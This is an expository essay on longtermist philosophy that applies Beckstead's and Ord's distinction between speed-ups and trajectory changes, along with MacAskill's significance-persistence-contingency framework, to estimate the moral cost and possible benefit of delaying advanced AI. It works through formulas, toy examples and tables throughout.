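# Speed-ups, trajectory changes and the moral cost of delaying AI

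## What separates a change of speed from a change of direction

Longtermism is the view in moral philosophy that the effects of present actions on the far future deserve great weight, often more than their effects on the present. Longterm
 writers distinguish two ways of affecting that future. A speed-up brings forward conditions that civilization was going to reach anyway, and a delay postpones them. A trajectory change alters which conditions civilization reaches at all. Philosophers use this distinction to set priorities among ways of doing good, and it bears directly on the policy dispute over whether to slow the development of artificial intelligence.

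Suppose that advanced AI, meaning AI able to do most research and economic work better than people, arrives one year later than it would have. The delay might only postpone the benefits, so that every cure and every rise in income AI would have brought comes a year late and history otherwise runs as before. Or it might change where civilization ends up. During the extra year, a laboratory might find a flaw in its safety methods, or a rival state might catch up with the leader, and advanced AI would then enter a different society. Postponing the benefits loses about a year of them, while a change in where civilization ends up can be a gain or a loss for as long as civilization lasts, so it matters a great deal which of the two a delay causes.

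### Beckstead's three kinds of benefit

The philosopher Nick Beckstead (2013), in *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future*, argues that what matters most, from a global perspective, is the general course along which our descendants develop over millions, billions and trillions of years. He calls this course the world's development trajectory and suggests picturing it as a set of graphs over time. One graph shows how rich people are, and others show what technologies they have, how happy they are, and how far their science and culture have developed. A final graph shows how well things are going overall.

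*Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, the philosopher Toby Ord's chapter in *Essays on longtermism* (2025), uses only that last graph. The height of the curve is the amount of value that civilization produces per unit of time. For a classical utilitarian, that would be the world's total happiness at that moment minus its total suffering. The area under the curve is the total value of the future, since it adds up the height over every year that civilization lasts. The method assumes that value belongs to particular times and can be added up across them, so it does not suit someone who cares about the average wellbeing of everyone who will ever live. It also leaves out rights and unbreakable rules.

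Beckstead sorts the good that an action can do into three kinds. The first is proximate benefits, which are fairly short-run and fairly predictable, as when a doctor cures a child's blindness and the child has a better life. The cure also has ripple effects, because the child grows up to be more productive and the parents have more time for other work. As a result, the country's economy may develop very slightly faster, or some invention may arrive a little earlier. Beckstead calls this speeding up development, because the world moves along the same trajectory more quickly. The third kind is a trajectory change, which alters the trajectory itself.

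Beckstead's example of a speed-up is the light bulb. If Thomas Edison had not invented it, someone else would have done so later, so Edison gave the world electric light some years earlier and hastened whatever development followed from that. Beckstead thinks something similar is probably true of computers and the printing press. The US Constitution is different because a specific group of men deliberated and produced a document that could easily have been another, and no later group would have written the same text. It still shapes policy, and the legal order that grew up around it makes it hard to change.

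The Constitution shows what social scientists call path dependence. Beckstead says this exists when the world could easily have had one arrangement, has another because of something in the past, and switching would now be hard or impossible. The textbook case is the QWERTY keyboard, whose layout happened to be convenient for making typewriters and persists because many people learned it and everyone gains from using the same one. Little of moral importance depends on the order of the keys, but Beckstead applies the same mechanism to effects that persist far longer than the standard examples.

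Trajectory changes vary greatly in size. The most extreme is an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. The loss of a well-loved species of dolphin would be a much smaller one. Lasting shifts in values or social norms fall in between, and might make the whole future a hundredth or a millionth better or worse. Beckstead and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, among others, disagree about how many of these changes are really possible. Bostrom thinks that good civilizations may tend to converge over time.

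Beckstead compares the kinds of benefit by their expected value, which is found by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding the results. He gives humanity at least a 1 per cent chance of surviving for a billion years and, if it does, at least a 1 per cent chance of surviving for 100 trillion. Multiplying 100 trillion years by both probabilities gives an expected future of at least 10 billion years. Cutting the risk of extinction by one in a million is then worth 10,000 expected years of civilization. He thinks a realistic speed-up of technological and moral progress would amount to decades at best.

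Those probabilities are Beckstead's judgement, and nobody has measured them. But the ranking survives large errors. If the expected future were a hundred times shorter, the same cut in risk would still be worth 100 years. The ranking would fail if we refused to count a tiny probability of an enormous benefit at its full expected value, and Beckstead admits that counting it in full leads to paradoxes of its own.

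### When a change of pace changes the course

One objection is that every speed-up is a trajectory change, and taken literally, this is correct. Beckstead's definition includes how well things are going at different points of time, and a speed-up changes that. If the trajectory is a set of graphs plotted against time, a curve that climbs a year earlier has a different height at almost every date.

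The distinction is still worth having, and we can keep it by ignoring dates for a moment. We can picture the condition of civilization as a point in a space with many dimensions, such as its technology, its capacity to coordinate and its wisdom, and history as a path through that space. Ord notes that anyone who pictures trajectories this way must choose whether to distinguish two histories that follow the same path at different speeds. For judging a delay, it helps to record the path and the speed separately. A delay changes only the timing if the slower history later passes through the same states as the faster one. It also changes the direction if the slower history enters states that the faster one never enters, or permanently misses some that the faster one reaches.

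The test would never find a pure delay if it were applied too strictly, because postponing anything large by a year changes who meets whom and which children are born, and the differences multiply. In *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024), Ord compares this to the butterfly effect and sets it aside because only a systematic change to the expected shape or length of the future could affect the case for progress. Beckstead makes a similar allowance in a footnote, saying that "trajectory" may have to mean a probability distribution over many possible trajectories. The test should therefore compare the probabilities of broad states (whether humanity survives, how it governs itself, what it values). A delay that changed none of these probabilities would count as pure, even if different people existed as a result.

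A change of speed can also cause a change of direction. Beckstead illustrates this with a calculation he labels speculative. He assumes that the next century holds a 1 per cent chance of war between major nuclear powers, a 1 per cent chance that such a war becomes a major nuclear war, and a 1 per cent chance that a major nuclear war kills everyone. He also assumes that completing the century's development in 99 years would lower the chance of the initial war from 1 per cent to 0.99 per cent. The risk of extinction would then fall by one in 100 million. With an expected future of 10 billion years, a one-year speed-up would therefore gain the equivalent of 100 years of civilization by reducing that risk.

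Beckstead is open to someone else producing a similar calculation with the opposite sign, but he thinks the effects on risk are unlikely to cancel out. The year itself may therefore matter little while its side effects matter a great deal, and we cannot tell whether those effects are good or bad just from knowing that progress sped up. Valuing a delay means counting both the postponement and any change of course it causes.

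With AI there is a particular reason to expect the second part. When Ord asks what a year of progress is worth, he imagines science, the economy, population, culture and moral norms all shifting together. If only AI is slowed, legislatures still sit, chip factories still go up, rival programmes continue and the population ages. After a year's delay, advanced AI arrives in a world that is a year older in most other respects. Ord calls advancing some kinds of progress relative to others "differential progress", and he treats it as a different intervention from advancing everything at once. A delay to AI alone is differential in this sense. The pure delay is an idealisation, useful because we can work out how much value it would lose. How far a real delay departs from it is an empirical question.

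### Two meanings of "speed-up"

Beckstead and Ord mean different things by speeding up. Beckstead's "speeding up development" is close to Ord's "advancement", which shifts the whole future course earlier by a fixed time. The opposite of an advancement is a delay. Ord reserves "speed-up" for a lasting rise in the rate of progress, so that civilization achieves in 100 years what would have taken 101, and in 1,000 years what would have taken 1,010. Its opposite is a slow-down. It is clearest to use "speed-up" in Beckstead's sense and to call Ord's versions "permanent speed-ups" and "permanent slow-downs".

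The difference is easy to miss over a few decades but very large over a millennium. The figures below give the year civilization reaches each of three stages of development on its default course, after a one-year delay, and under a permanent slow-down that makes every stage take 1 per cent longer.

| Default course | One-year delay | Permanent 1 per cent slow-down |
|---|---|---|
| Year 10 | Year 11 | Year 10.1 |
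| Year 100 | Year 101 | Year 101 |
| Year 1,000 | Year 1,001 | Year 1,010 |

A later arrival of AI usually shouldn't be classed as a permanent slow-down, even though AI may itself raise the pace of progress. Ord points out that if a permanent speed-up was bound to happen anyway, someone who makes it happen now has only brought it forward, which is an advancement. He thinks this is probably true of agriculture, which arose independently in at least five parts of the world. Scholars disagree more about whether the industrial revolution was bound to happen.

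The same reasoning applies to a delay. Suppose that AI multiplies the pace of progress by ten. If it arrives in year 10, then by year 20 civilization has made as much progress as it would have made in 110 years at the old pace. If it arrives in year 11, and ordinary progress continues during the wait, civilization reaches the same point in year 20.9. It stays nine-tenths of a year behind from then on, which is slightly less than the delay to AI because of the progress made during the wait. Civilization would fall further and further behind only if AI never came.

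### What can vary in a delay to AI

Proposals to slow AI range in length from weeks to decades. At the short end, the developer Anthropic delayed its next model's pretraining (the long first stage in which a model learns from a large body of data) by at least six weeks from November 2026, according to the passage from its chief executive's essay in StanislavKrym (2026), *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*. Longer versions go back at least to a 2023 debate among longtermists, forecasters and activists, which the blog Astral Codex Ten summarised in *Pause For Thought*. Some participants wanted to pause just before AI becomes dangerous, for no longer than the leader's margin over its rivals, which would mean slightly under two years if China were two years behind. Others wanted to wait until governments had built a regulator, or to stop altogether, which the blog's author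 thought might delay AI by a few decades.

The scope of a pause matters as much as its length. Most participants had in mind a pause on frontier models, such as those trained with more computing power than GPT-4, a threshold that developers passed long ago. Work on smaller models and new uses of existing ones could continue, so this pause would postpone fewer of AI's benefits than stopping all AI for the same period.

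A pause may also bind one developer or all of them. If a single company stops, it delays advanced AI only if it would have got there first or if others build on its work. Otherwise the company loses its place and the date hardly changes. *Pause For Thought* records the worry that the developers most concerned about safety are the most likely to honour a pause, and would hand their lead to less careful rivals. In that case, a policy that looks like a change of speed would be almost entirely a change of direction, because nearly all of its effect would be on who builds the technology.

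The length of a delay also depends on whether developers make up the lost time. Most people in the 2023 debate thought that companies needed more than six months to prepare for their next big training run anyway, so the six-month pause that an open letter requested that year might have delayed nothing. They also discussed compute overhang, in which chips keep improving while training stops, so developers can jump to the larger models that the new hardware allows when the pause ends. *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (UA.News, 2026) reports a milder form of catching up at Anthropic, where smaller-scale research continued and would recover some of the six weeks, though by no means all. If developers recover all the lost time, later generations lose none, but the route has still changed because a sudden jump has replaced gradual progress. A pause can therefore alter the risk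 even if it causes almost no delay.

The people who start a pause may not control how long it lasts. Matthew Barnett, one of the participants in 2023, pointed to moratoria that began as temporary and became permanent, such as the ban on above-ground nuclear tests. A permanent halt to advanced AI would fail the test of shared states, because civilization would never reach any states that only AI could make possible. The halt would therefore be a trajectory change, and if the loss were drastic enough, it would meet the definition of an existential catastrophe even if everyone were alive and well.

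## What a pure postponement costs

If a delay changes only the timing of history, the value lost depends only on how long the delay lasts, how much value civilization produces per year now and will produce per year at the end, and whether postponing progress also postpones the end. Neither what happens in between nor how long it takes affects the result. Ord derived this result for advancements, which shift the whole future earlier, and the same algebra covers delays with the sign reversed.

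Let year 0 be the present and τ the time when civilization ends. The curve of value over time has height v(t) at time t, so its height is v0 now and vτ at the end. The total value of the future is the curve's average height multiplied by τ. The length of the delay is δt.

### Two kinds of ending

Civilization might have a fixed end time, which falls on the same date however fast it develops. Ord gives the examples of the sun burning out, a supervolcanic eruption and an asteroid impact. A delay holds civilization at its present level for a period δt, after which history runs as it would have done, only later. Because the end does not move, civilization never reaches the last stretch of its original history. It has gained a stretch worth v0δt and lost one worth about vτδt, so the loss is

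(vτ − v0)δt.

With an advancement, civilization skips a stretch at the present level and adds one at the final level, for a net gain of the same amount. The formula is approximate because it treats value as constant within each stretch. Ord notes that if value changes by less than 5 per cent a year, the figure for each stretch is accurate to within 5 per cent for a shift of up to a year.

Other endings depend on progress. Ord imagines a technology like nuclear weapons, but more destructive and easier to obtain, whose discovery inevitably leads to extinction soon afterwards. His other examples are exhausted resources and the slow build-up of bureaucracy or decadence. Delaying all progress postpones such an ending too. Civilization then lives through its whole original history plus an extra period at the present level, so the delay gains v0δt. Ord compares an advancement in this case to skipping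 a good early track on an album that keeps improving. The listener reaches the best songs sooner but hears one song fewer, whereas a delay is like playing the early track twice.

In a toy example, a civilization lasts four years by default and produces 1, 2, 3 and 4 units of value in successive years. A delay makes it repeat its first year.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 | Total |
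|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No delay | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | – | 10 |
| One-year delay, fixed end time | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | – | 7 |
| One-year delay, progress-driven end time | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 11 |

With a fixed end time, the delay reduces the total by 3 units, which is the final year's 4 minus the first year's 1. With a progress-driven end time, it increases the total by 1. The delayed civilization is worse off in years 2, 3 and 4, but its extra fifth year more than makes up for this. Ord shows that this holds whatever the shape of the curve, and for average wellbeing over the period as well as the total. So we can accept the result without thinking that a longer future is better simply because more people live in it.

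This assumes that the present is worth having. Someone who thinks that the suffering of animals on factory farms outweighs everything good in human lives might put v0 below zero. On that view a delay repeats a bad year, so it reduces total value even when it postpones the end. If the end time is fixed, the delay loses more value than it would if v0 were positive.

### Why a longer future does not raise the cost

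The total loss from a delay does not grow with the length of the future, even though a delayed civilization stays behind schedule for as long as it exists. At any date t, it has reached only v(t − δt) instead of v(t), a shortfall of about v′(t)δt, where v′(t) is the slope of the curve at that date. The slope, added up over the whole of history, gives the total rise, vτ − v0, so the total loss is about (vτ − v0)δt. Delaying a long, gentle climb therefore loses as much as delaying a short, steep one to the same height, because the long climb has more years with a smaller shortfall in each.

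Suppose a civilization produces 1 unit of value a year today. This rises to 10 units a year over the next thousand years and stays there until the civilization ends after a million years, for a total of about 10 million units. If the end time is fixed, a one-year delay loses 9 units. That is nine times the value produced this year, but slightly less than one part in a million of the total. If the civilization lasted a billion years, the delay would still lose 9 units, but out of about 10 billion.

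All of that loss falls within the thousand years of the climb. Once the delayed civilization reaches the plateau, each year is as good as it would have been without the delay. Whether the delay is a net loss or a net gain then depends on when civilization ends. If the end date stays the same, the net loss is 9 units. If the delay also pushes the end back by a year, civilization gets one more year on the plateau, worth 10 units, and finishes 1 unit ahead.

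Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, has argued that the pace of progress makes little difference to very long-term outcomes. If civilization eventually reaches a plateau, where conditions are as good as they can get, arriving a little earlier hardly matters to the people who live long afterwards. Ord replies that the amount at stake can still be enormous, because it grows with the height of the plateau. If our descendants filled billions of billions of worlds, one extra year at that scale would be worth a great deal. He thinks the plateau is a reason to rank preventing catastrophe above speeding up progress, because the value of preventing catastrophe also grows with the length of the future. But he does not think it suggests that faster progress might be harmful, which would require progress to bring our end closer. He is also unsure that we will reach a plateau, mainly because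 we may not survive that long.

The two positions are compatible. Christiano is right that people on the plateau lose nothing and that the loss is a tiny share of the whole. But a tiny share of a vast total can still be larger than anything else we could achieve this year, as Ord rightly points out. Whether we should call the loss from a delay negligible depends on what we compare it with.

### How likely a fixed end has to be

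Nobody knows which kind of ending civilization will have. Let q be the probability that its end time is fixed. In the million-year example, a one-year delay loses 9 units with probability q and gains 1 unit with probability 1 − q, so the expected loss is

9q − (1 − q) = 10q − 1.

A pure delay breaks even in expectation at q = 10 per cent, with an expected gain below that and an expected loss above it. At q = 50 per cent, the expected loss is 4 units. In general, the break-even probability is v0 divided by vτ, so if the final years were a thousand times as good as the present one, any chance of a fixed end above 0.1 per cent would make the delay an expected loss. Ord gives the 10 per cent figure himself and thinks this is a promising way to defend the case for progress, but he does not estimate q.

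The break-even point is low because the calculation assumes that the final years are very good, but a civilization that survives until its sun burns out may be long past its best by then. If its last years were worth half a unit each, a one-year delay would lose half a unit at the end and add a present year worth 1. The delay would then be a gain under both kinds of ending, whatever the value of q.

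An end time may also be partly fixed and partly driven by progress, for instance if civilization faces both asteroids and dangerous inventions. In the million-year example, a one-year delay loses 9 units in the climb. It breaks even if it also makes the expected end nine-tenths of a year later, because that extra time at the plateau adds 9 units.

Ord extends this reasoning from extinction to a global totalitarian regime that permanently holds quality of life below today's level. The effect of a delay depends on whether the regime would come to power at a certain date or at a certain stage of development. If advanced AI were certain to bring about such a regime, or human extinction, soon after it arrived, a one-year delay would gain roughly one more year of ordinary life before the catastrophe, which is a real but small benefit. A delay that prevented the catastrophe would be worth the whole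 future that followed, but it would no longer be a pure delay.

Economists have rarely asked which kind of ending to expect. Ord blames the common modelling assumption that progress continues for ever. Under that assumption, a delay makes later years worse and never adds a final year to make up for it. He finds this uncomfortably like a Ponzi scheme, because an advancement gives people in one year benefits taken from the next, and there is no last year to bear the loss. Economists who give later wellbeing less weight than earlier wellbeing can also miss the problem, because the end then has little effect on their totals.

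### Ground made up, and ground lost for good

A delay need not last for ever. Suppose that civilization has made up all the lost ground by some date te, when its value per year has reached ve, and that the original schedule then resumes. Reversing Ord's formula for a temporary advancement gives a loss of

(ve − v0)δt.

The loss no longer depends on the final value or on which of the two kinds of ending occurs, because civilization is back on schedule long before it ends. A one-year delay loses almost nothing if civilization catches up while value is still close to today's level, and 1 unit if it catches up when value has doubled. A pause in AI training might fit the first case, if the hardware that accumulates during the pause lets developers catch up within a few years.

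Catching up can make a delay worse, though. In the million-year example, a permanent one-year delay with a progress-driven end time gains 1 unit, but if civilization catches up just after it reaches the plateau, it loses 9 units. It has already lived through the slower climb, and catching up removes the extra year it would have had at the end. Ord notes that a temporary advancement does the most good when it ends just as value reaches its peak. For the same reason, a delay does the most harm when civilization catches up exactly at the peak.

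Recovery may also be partial. Suppose civilization quickly regains eleven months of a lost year but stays one month behind from then on. It loses about 0.75 units (a twelfth of 9) if the end time is fixed, but gains a twelfth of a unit if the end time is progress-driven.

A permanent slow-down works differently because the gap in time keeps widening. If every stage of development takes 1 per cent longer and the end time is fixed, the loss is about

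0.01 × (vτ − v̄) × τ,

where v̄ is the average value per year over the whole future. The length of the future now appears in the formula. Imagine a civilization whose value climbs in a straight line from 1 to 10 over its entire million years, so that it averages 5.5. A permanent 1 per cent slow-down costs it about 45,000 units, against 9 for a one-year delay. Over a billion years the slow-down would cost 45 million units and the one-year delay would still cost 9.

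Even so, the loss from a slow-down grows with the length of the future only if value keeps rising. For the civilization that climbs for a thousand years and then levels off, the slow-down stretches the climb to 1,010 years. The ten additional years fall short of the plateau by an average of 4.5 units each, so the total loss is 45 units, the same as from a five-year delay. This loss is the same whether the plateau lasts a million years or a billion.

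The slow-down becomes a gain instead of a loss when the end time is progress-driven, because it then lengthens every stage, including the plateau. The million-year civilization would last an extra 10,000 years and gain about 100,000 units. In practice, it is hard to see how anyone could make civilization pass through its best period 1 per cent more slowly for a million years.

### How much survival would pay for a delay

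We can compare the cost of a delay with the value of a better chance of survival, if we put both in the same units. Ord uses a simple model in which all the near-term risk of existential catastrophe arises at the present moment and a catastrophe reduces the value of the future to zero. If something raises the chance of survival by a proportion r, it raises the expected value of the future by the same proportion, which is worth r × v̄ × τ. A delay with a fixed end time loses (vτ − v0)δt. Setting the two equal and solving for r gives

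r = (δt ÷ τ) × (vτ − v0) ÷ v̄.

If civilization spends most of its time on a high plateau, the total rise in value is close to the average value, so the last part of the formula is close to 1 and the exchange rate is about δt/τ. A delay is then worthwhile if it raises the chance of survival by a larger proportion than the share of civilization's lifespan it takes up. For a one-year delay and a million-year future, that threshold is about one in a million. In the worked example it is exactly 0.9 in a million, because the rise is 9 and the average is 10.

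The proportion is relative to the existing chance of survival. If that chance is 80 per cent, the delay has to raise it only to about 80.00007 per cent. Raising it to 81 per cent would be a proportional gain of 1.25 per cent, worth 125,000 units in the example. At a loss of 9 units a year, that would offset a delay of nearly 13,900 years. The result would change little if a catastrophe were not a total loss. Ord notes that if a tenth of the future's value remained afterwards, the benefit of avoiding the catastrophe would be only a tenth smaller.

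Ord thinks that a one-in-a-million improvement in survival would be much easier to achieve than advancing all progress by one year, which might take about as much work as everyone alive does in a year. The gap in effort is smaller for a delay to AI, since a government can postpone one technology with far less effort than it takes to advance all of them. But postponing one technology also loses less than postponing everything, so a one-year delay to AI would lose less than 9 units if other progress carried on.

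A delay needs a larger gain to justify it if the future is shorter. A one-year delay needs a gain of about one in a thousand if civilization will last a thousand years, and one in a hundred if it will last a century. When we are unsure how long it will last, we should use the expected length, as Beckstead does. If there is a 99 per cent chance of a thousand-year future and a 1 per cent chance of a million-year one, with similar value per year in both, the expected length is almost 11,000 years, so a gain of about one in 11,000 is enough. Most of that expected length comes from the unlikely case, so someone who gives a very long future even a small probability will need only a small gain to justify a pure delay.

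The exchange rate does not show whether delaying AI would raise or lower the chance of survival. A delay that lowered that chance by one in a million would lose about twice as much value as a pure delay. If the end time is progress-driven, so that a pure delay gains 1 unit, a fall in the chance of survival of one part in 10 million would cancel the gain. So for a long future, the effect on risk determines whether a delay is worthwhile, unless that effect is extraordinarily small.

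### Futures in which a year is expensive

The simple exchange rate assumes that civilization's final value is not far above its average, so it does not hold if value keeps growing exponentially until a fixed end. If growth is 2 per cent a year, a one-year delay makes every later year about 2 per cent worse, and so loses about 2 per cent of the future's total value. The chance of survival would have to rise by about 2 per cent to make up for this, whether the future lasted a thousand years or a million. Most of the value in such a future comes in its last few decades, and the delay removes one of those years.

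Ord doubts that value can grow like this for very long. Economies have grown exponentially for a few centuries, but wellbeing need not grow in proportion to income, and physical limits would eventually slow economic growth. At 2 per cent a year, value would multiply by about 10^86 over 10,000 years. That would require each atom within our reach to support more value than the whole of present civilization does.

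Growth through space is a more plausible way for value to keep rising, and it changes the exchange rate much less. A civilization that spreads in all directions at a steady speed fills a volume that grows with the cube of time. Ord suggests that if every settled region goes on producing value, value per year also grows with the cube of time. The average over the whole period is then a quarter of the final value, so a one-year delay in a million-year future must raise the chance of survival by four in a million, instead of one in a million, to make up for the lost value. If each region instead supplies resources that civilization can use only once, value per year grows with the square of time and the figure is three in a million.

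A delay would also lose a lot of value if the future had a very high and narrow peak. Suppose that the million-year civilization has one decade that produces a million units a year, and that this decade must end on a certain date for reasons outside the civilization's control. The decade doubles the total value of the future to about 20 million units. If a one-year delay makes the civilization reach this peak a year late, it gets nine of these years instead of ten and loses a million units, or 5 per cent of the total. We would need a specific reason to expect such a peak with a fixed end date, beyond a general belief that the future will be good.

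### Stars and galaxies

The best-known argument about what we lose by delay is Bostrom's astronomical waste argument, from 2003. Stars are burning with nobody to use their energy, so every year before our descendants settle other star systems wastes resources that could have supported worthwhile lives. Bostrom assumed that the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes ours, contains about 10 trillion stars, and that the region around an average star could support 10 billion people. On those figures, each second of delay loses the potential for more than 10 trillion human lives. If computers could run conscious minds using the energy of those stars, the loss would be about 10²⁹ lives a second.

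Bostrom concluded that utilitarians should put safety first, even though those figures seem to favour developing technology as fast as possible. Galaxies last for billions of years, whereas any delay we could realistically cause or prevent lasts for years or decades. Reducing existential risk by one percentage point would therefore be worth a delay of more than 10 million years. This is the same exchange rate on a larger scale, since 10 million years is 1 per cent of a billion. Ord classes Bostrom's case as a temporary advancement, because settling the stars earlier brings forward the growth of civilization without changing when the stars die.

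Postponement also reduces how much of the universe we can reach. In the standard model of cosmology, the expansion of space is accelerating, so distant galaxies eventually become impossible to reach even at the speed of light. Ord calculates in *The Edges of Our Universe* (2021) that the region we could still affect has a radius of 16.5 billion light years and contains about 20 billion galaxies. Its radius shrinks by about one light year every year. Because volume depends on the cube of the radius, the proportion of the volume lost each year is three times the proportion of the radius, or about one part in 5 billion, which is roughly three galaxies. In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord gives the same figure and argues that this relative loss matters, rather than the absolute loss, which might seem to call for a desperate rush.

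The losses from longer delays in setting out, by Ord's calculations, are as follows.

| Delay before setting out | Share of reachable galaxies lost |
|---|---|
| 1 million years | about 0.02% |
| 10 million years | about 0.2% |
| 100 million years | about 2% |
| 1 billion years | about 20% |
| 10 billion years | about 80% |
| 150 billion years | nearly all |

Ord estimates that each year of delay loses one part in 5 billion of the galaxies we could reach, or one per cent every 50 million years. Participants in online debates about speeding up AI have used half that figure, one part in 10 billion a year, but it would be hard to find a decision that the difference would change. Bostrom's figure is higher, at one per cent every 10 million years, but he compares the delay with the lifespan of galaxies, while Ord counts the galaxies that drift out of reach. By Ord's measure, a delay of one year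 would make up for its loss if it improved the speed of our spacecraft, our chance of surviving to launch them, or the quality of what we did in each galaxy by one part in 5 billion.

Even these figures may overstate the loss from delaying AI by a year. They assume that departure is also delayed by a full year, but our descendants would have thousands or millions of years to make up the lost time. The proportional losses are nearly the same for spacecraft travelling at anything from 2 to 100 per cent of the speed of light, so the figures do not depend on very optimistic engineering. Ord warns, however, that these limits may not apply if the expansion of space turns out not to be accelerating, as the standard cosmological model says it is, and that someone would then have to redo the analysis.

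A civilization that never leaves Earth loses no galaxies by waiting, but its future is shorter, so each year of delay is a larger share of it. Ord estimates that Earth will stay habitable for roughly another billion years. A typical species lasts about a million. If our descendants stayed on Earth at a high plateau until a fixed end, a one-year delay would lose them about one part in a billion of their future if they lasted as long as Earth is habitable, and one part in a million if they lasted as long as a typical species.

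## Significance, persistence and contingency applied to a delay

A delay to AI may postpone its benefits and also change how the future goes, and these two effects can differ greatly in size. One way to compare them is to take one feature of the world at a time and work out how much value it adds per year, how long it lasts, and how much of that time depends on the delay. The philosopher William MacAskill popularised this method in *What We Owe the Future* (2022), where he calls the three factors significance, persistence and contingency.

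MacAskill's example is the extinction of the glyptodonts, giant relatives of the armadillo that people wiped out by hunting about 12,000 years ago. The extinction's significance is how much worse the world is at any one time without glyptodonts, including the loss of the species, the effect on its ecosystems, and the loss of meat and shells that people could have used. Its persistence is extremely high because the animals will never come back. But MacAskill guesses that its contingency was low, because if the hunters who killed the last glyptodonts had spared them, another group would probably have killed them later. *Jane Eyre* is at the other extreme of contingency, because nobody else would have written it if Charlotte Brontë hadn't.

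The benefits of advanced AI may be like the glyptodonts' extinction in that they could last for a very long time and still depend very little on whether a government delays them by a year.

### The formulas

MacAskill, Thomas and Vallinder (2022), in *The Significance, Persistence, Contingency Framework*, give each factor an exact definition. They consider a feature of the world, which can be anything that adds or removes value, from a headache to the existence of civilization, and an event that affects it. V is the total value the feature contributes if the event happens, and T is how long the feature lasts in that case. ΔV and ΔT are the differences the event makes to V and T, compared with what would have happened otherwise. The three factors are then

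Sig = ΔV ÷ ΔT, Per = T, Con = ΔT ÷ T.

When we multiply significance, persistence and contingency, T and ΔT cancel and leave ΔV, the value that the event adds. Contingency is 1 if the feature would never have existed without the event, and 0 if the event makes no difference to how long the feature lasts.

In their worked example, a feature becomes more valuable over four periods. Without the event it is present in only two of them.

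| | Period 1 | Period 2 | Period 3 | Period 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value if present | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| Without the event | absent | present | present | absent |
| With the event | present | present | present | present |

Persistence is 4 because the feature lasts four periods with the event. Contingency is 1/2 because two of those periods depend on the event. Significance is 9/2, the average value of the two added periods, which are worth 1 and 8. The product is 4 × 1/2 × 9/2 = 9, the same as adding 1 and 8 directly.

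Significance here is the feature's average value over the added time only. The average over all four periods is 15/4, and using that as a shortcut would give 7.5 instead of 9. MacAskill and colleagues accept such shortcuts as rough approximations, and think even rough estimates can be useful when the events being compared differ in value by many orders of magnitude.

Persistence multiplied by contingency always equals ΔT, the time that the event adds. Even if an event's persistence is very long, we therefore cannot judge its importance until we also know its contingency.

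### When the outcome is uncertain

We rarely know how long a feature will last, so MacAskill and colleagues also give a version that uses expected values. Writing E[V] and E[T] for the expected value and expected duration of the feature if the event happens, the definitions become

Sig = ΔE[V] ÷ ΔE[T], Per = E[T], Con = ΔE[T] ÷ E[T].

Their product is the change in expected value. An event can now raise the expected duration by making the feature more likely to exist or by making it last longer if it does.

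They warn against estimating average significance, persistence and contingency separately and then multiplying them. Suppose governments sign a treaty on AI this year, and two cases are equally likely. In the first, the treaty lasts a million years, but governments would have signed it next year anyway, so signing now adds one year. In the second, the treaty lasts only 100 years, and signing now adds 50 of them. On average, signing now adds 25.5 years. But average persistence is 500,050 years and average contingency is just over 25 per cent, so multiplying the averages gives about 125,000 years, nearly 5,000 times the correct figure.

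The error comes from combining the long duration in the first case with the high contingency in the second. We can avoid it by working out the added years in each case before averaging. Using the expected-value definitions also avoids it, since contingency is then 25.5 divided by 500,050, or about 0.005 per cent. Anyone who believes that the rules we set for AI could last for millions of years, and that a delay could greatly affect them, should check that both are true in the same scenario.

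### Two features of the same delay

Suppose a government is deciding whether to delay advanced AI by one year. The figures below are illustrative, chosen to keep the arithmetic simple.

The first feature is having the benefits of advanced AI. Without the delay, society would have them for a million years, until a fixed end time. The delay removes one of those years, so its contingency is about minus one in a million. Multiplying this by the persistence of a million years gives a loss of one year's benefits. As with any pure delay, a longer future would not increase the loss, because if the benefits lasted a billion years, persistence would be a thousand times greater and contingency a thousand times smaller.

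The second feature is a well-governed future in which, say, no small group holds unchecked power and people can still correct their mistakes. Suppose such a future would also last a million years, and the delay raises its probability from 50 to 51 per cent. The delay then adds 10,000 years to its expected duration, raising it from 500,000 to 510,000, so the contingency is 10,000 ÷ 510,000, or about 2 per cent.

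If the two features have equal significance, the gain from a one-point rise in the probability of good governance is 10,000 times as large as the loss from the delay. If the delay instead reduced the probability to 49 per cent, the loss from worse governance would be just as large as that gain, and the lost year of benefits would add to it. The lost year would outweigh a one-point rise only if a year of AI's benefits were worth more than 10,000 times as much as the improvement that good governance makes in a year. If the two were equally significant, the lost year would outweigh the rise only if the rise were smaller than one in a million.

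People who want to slow AI down usually have something like the second feature in mind. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, said in an interview for Axios' *First look* (2026) that delaying superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, "gives society more time to prepare". This is a reason to expect good governance to become more likely, but other things can also go wrong during a year's delay. We can use the formulas to work out how much a change in the probability of good governance would matter, but we need other evidence to judge whether it would rise or fall.

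### How long good governance makes a difference

The gain from the second feature is so large because a well-governed future and a badly governed one stay different for a million years. If life became the same in both after 500 years, a one-point rise in probability would gain only 1 per cent of 500 years, or 5 years of good governance. If that happened after 100 years, the gain would be 1 year, exactly enough to make up for the lost year of AI's benefits. The table also shows the gain from a smaller rise in probability.

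| Years until the two futures converge | Gain from a 1-point rise | Gain from a 0.1-point rise |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 10,000 years | 1,000 years |
| 10,000 | 100 years | 10 years |
| 500 | 5 years | 0.5 years |
| 100 | 1 year | 0.1 years |

These totals are the same whether the futures converge on good governance or on bad, although the separate factors differ greatly. If every society eventually becomes badly governed, good governance lasts 500 years at most, and a one-point rise has low persistence and a contingency of about 2 per cent. If they all become well governed instead, good governance persists for nearly a million years, but contingency falls to about five in a million. The delay adds 5 expected years in both cases.

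When we do not know how long the difference will last, an unlikely long-lasting case can account for almost all of the expected gain, just as it can for the expected length of the future. Suppose there is a 99 per cent chance that the two futures converge after 100 years and a 1 per cent chance that they stay different for a million. A one-percentage-point rise in the probability of good governance then gains about 101 expected years, 100 of them from the 1 per cent chance. In *Visualizations of the significance*, an online guide to the method, Jakob (2022) points out that good data are much harder to get for such extreme cases than for likely ones.

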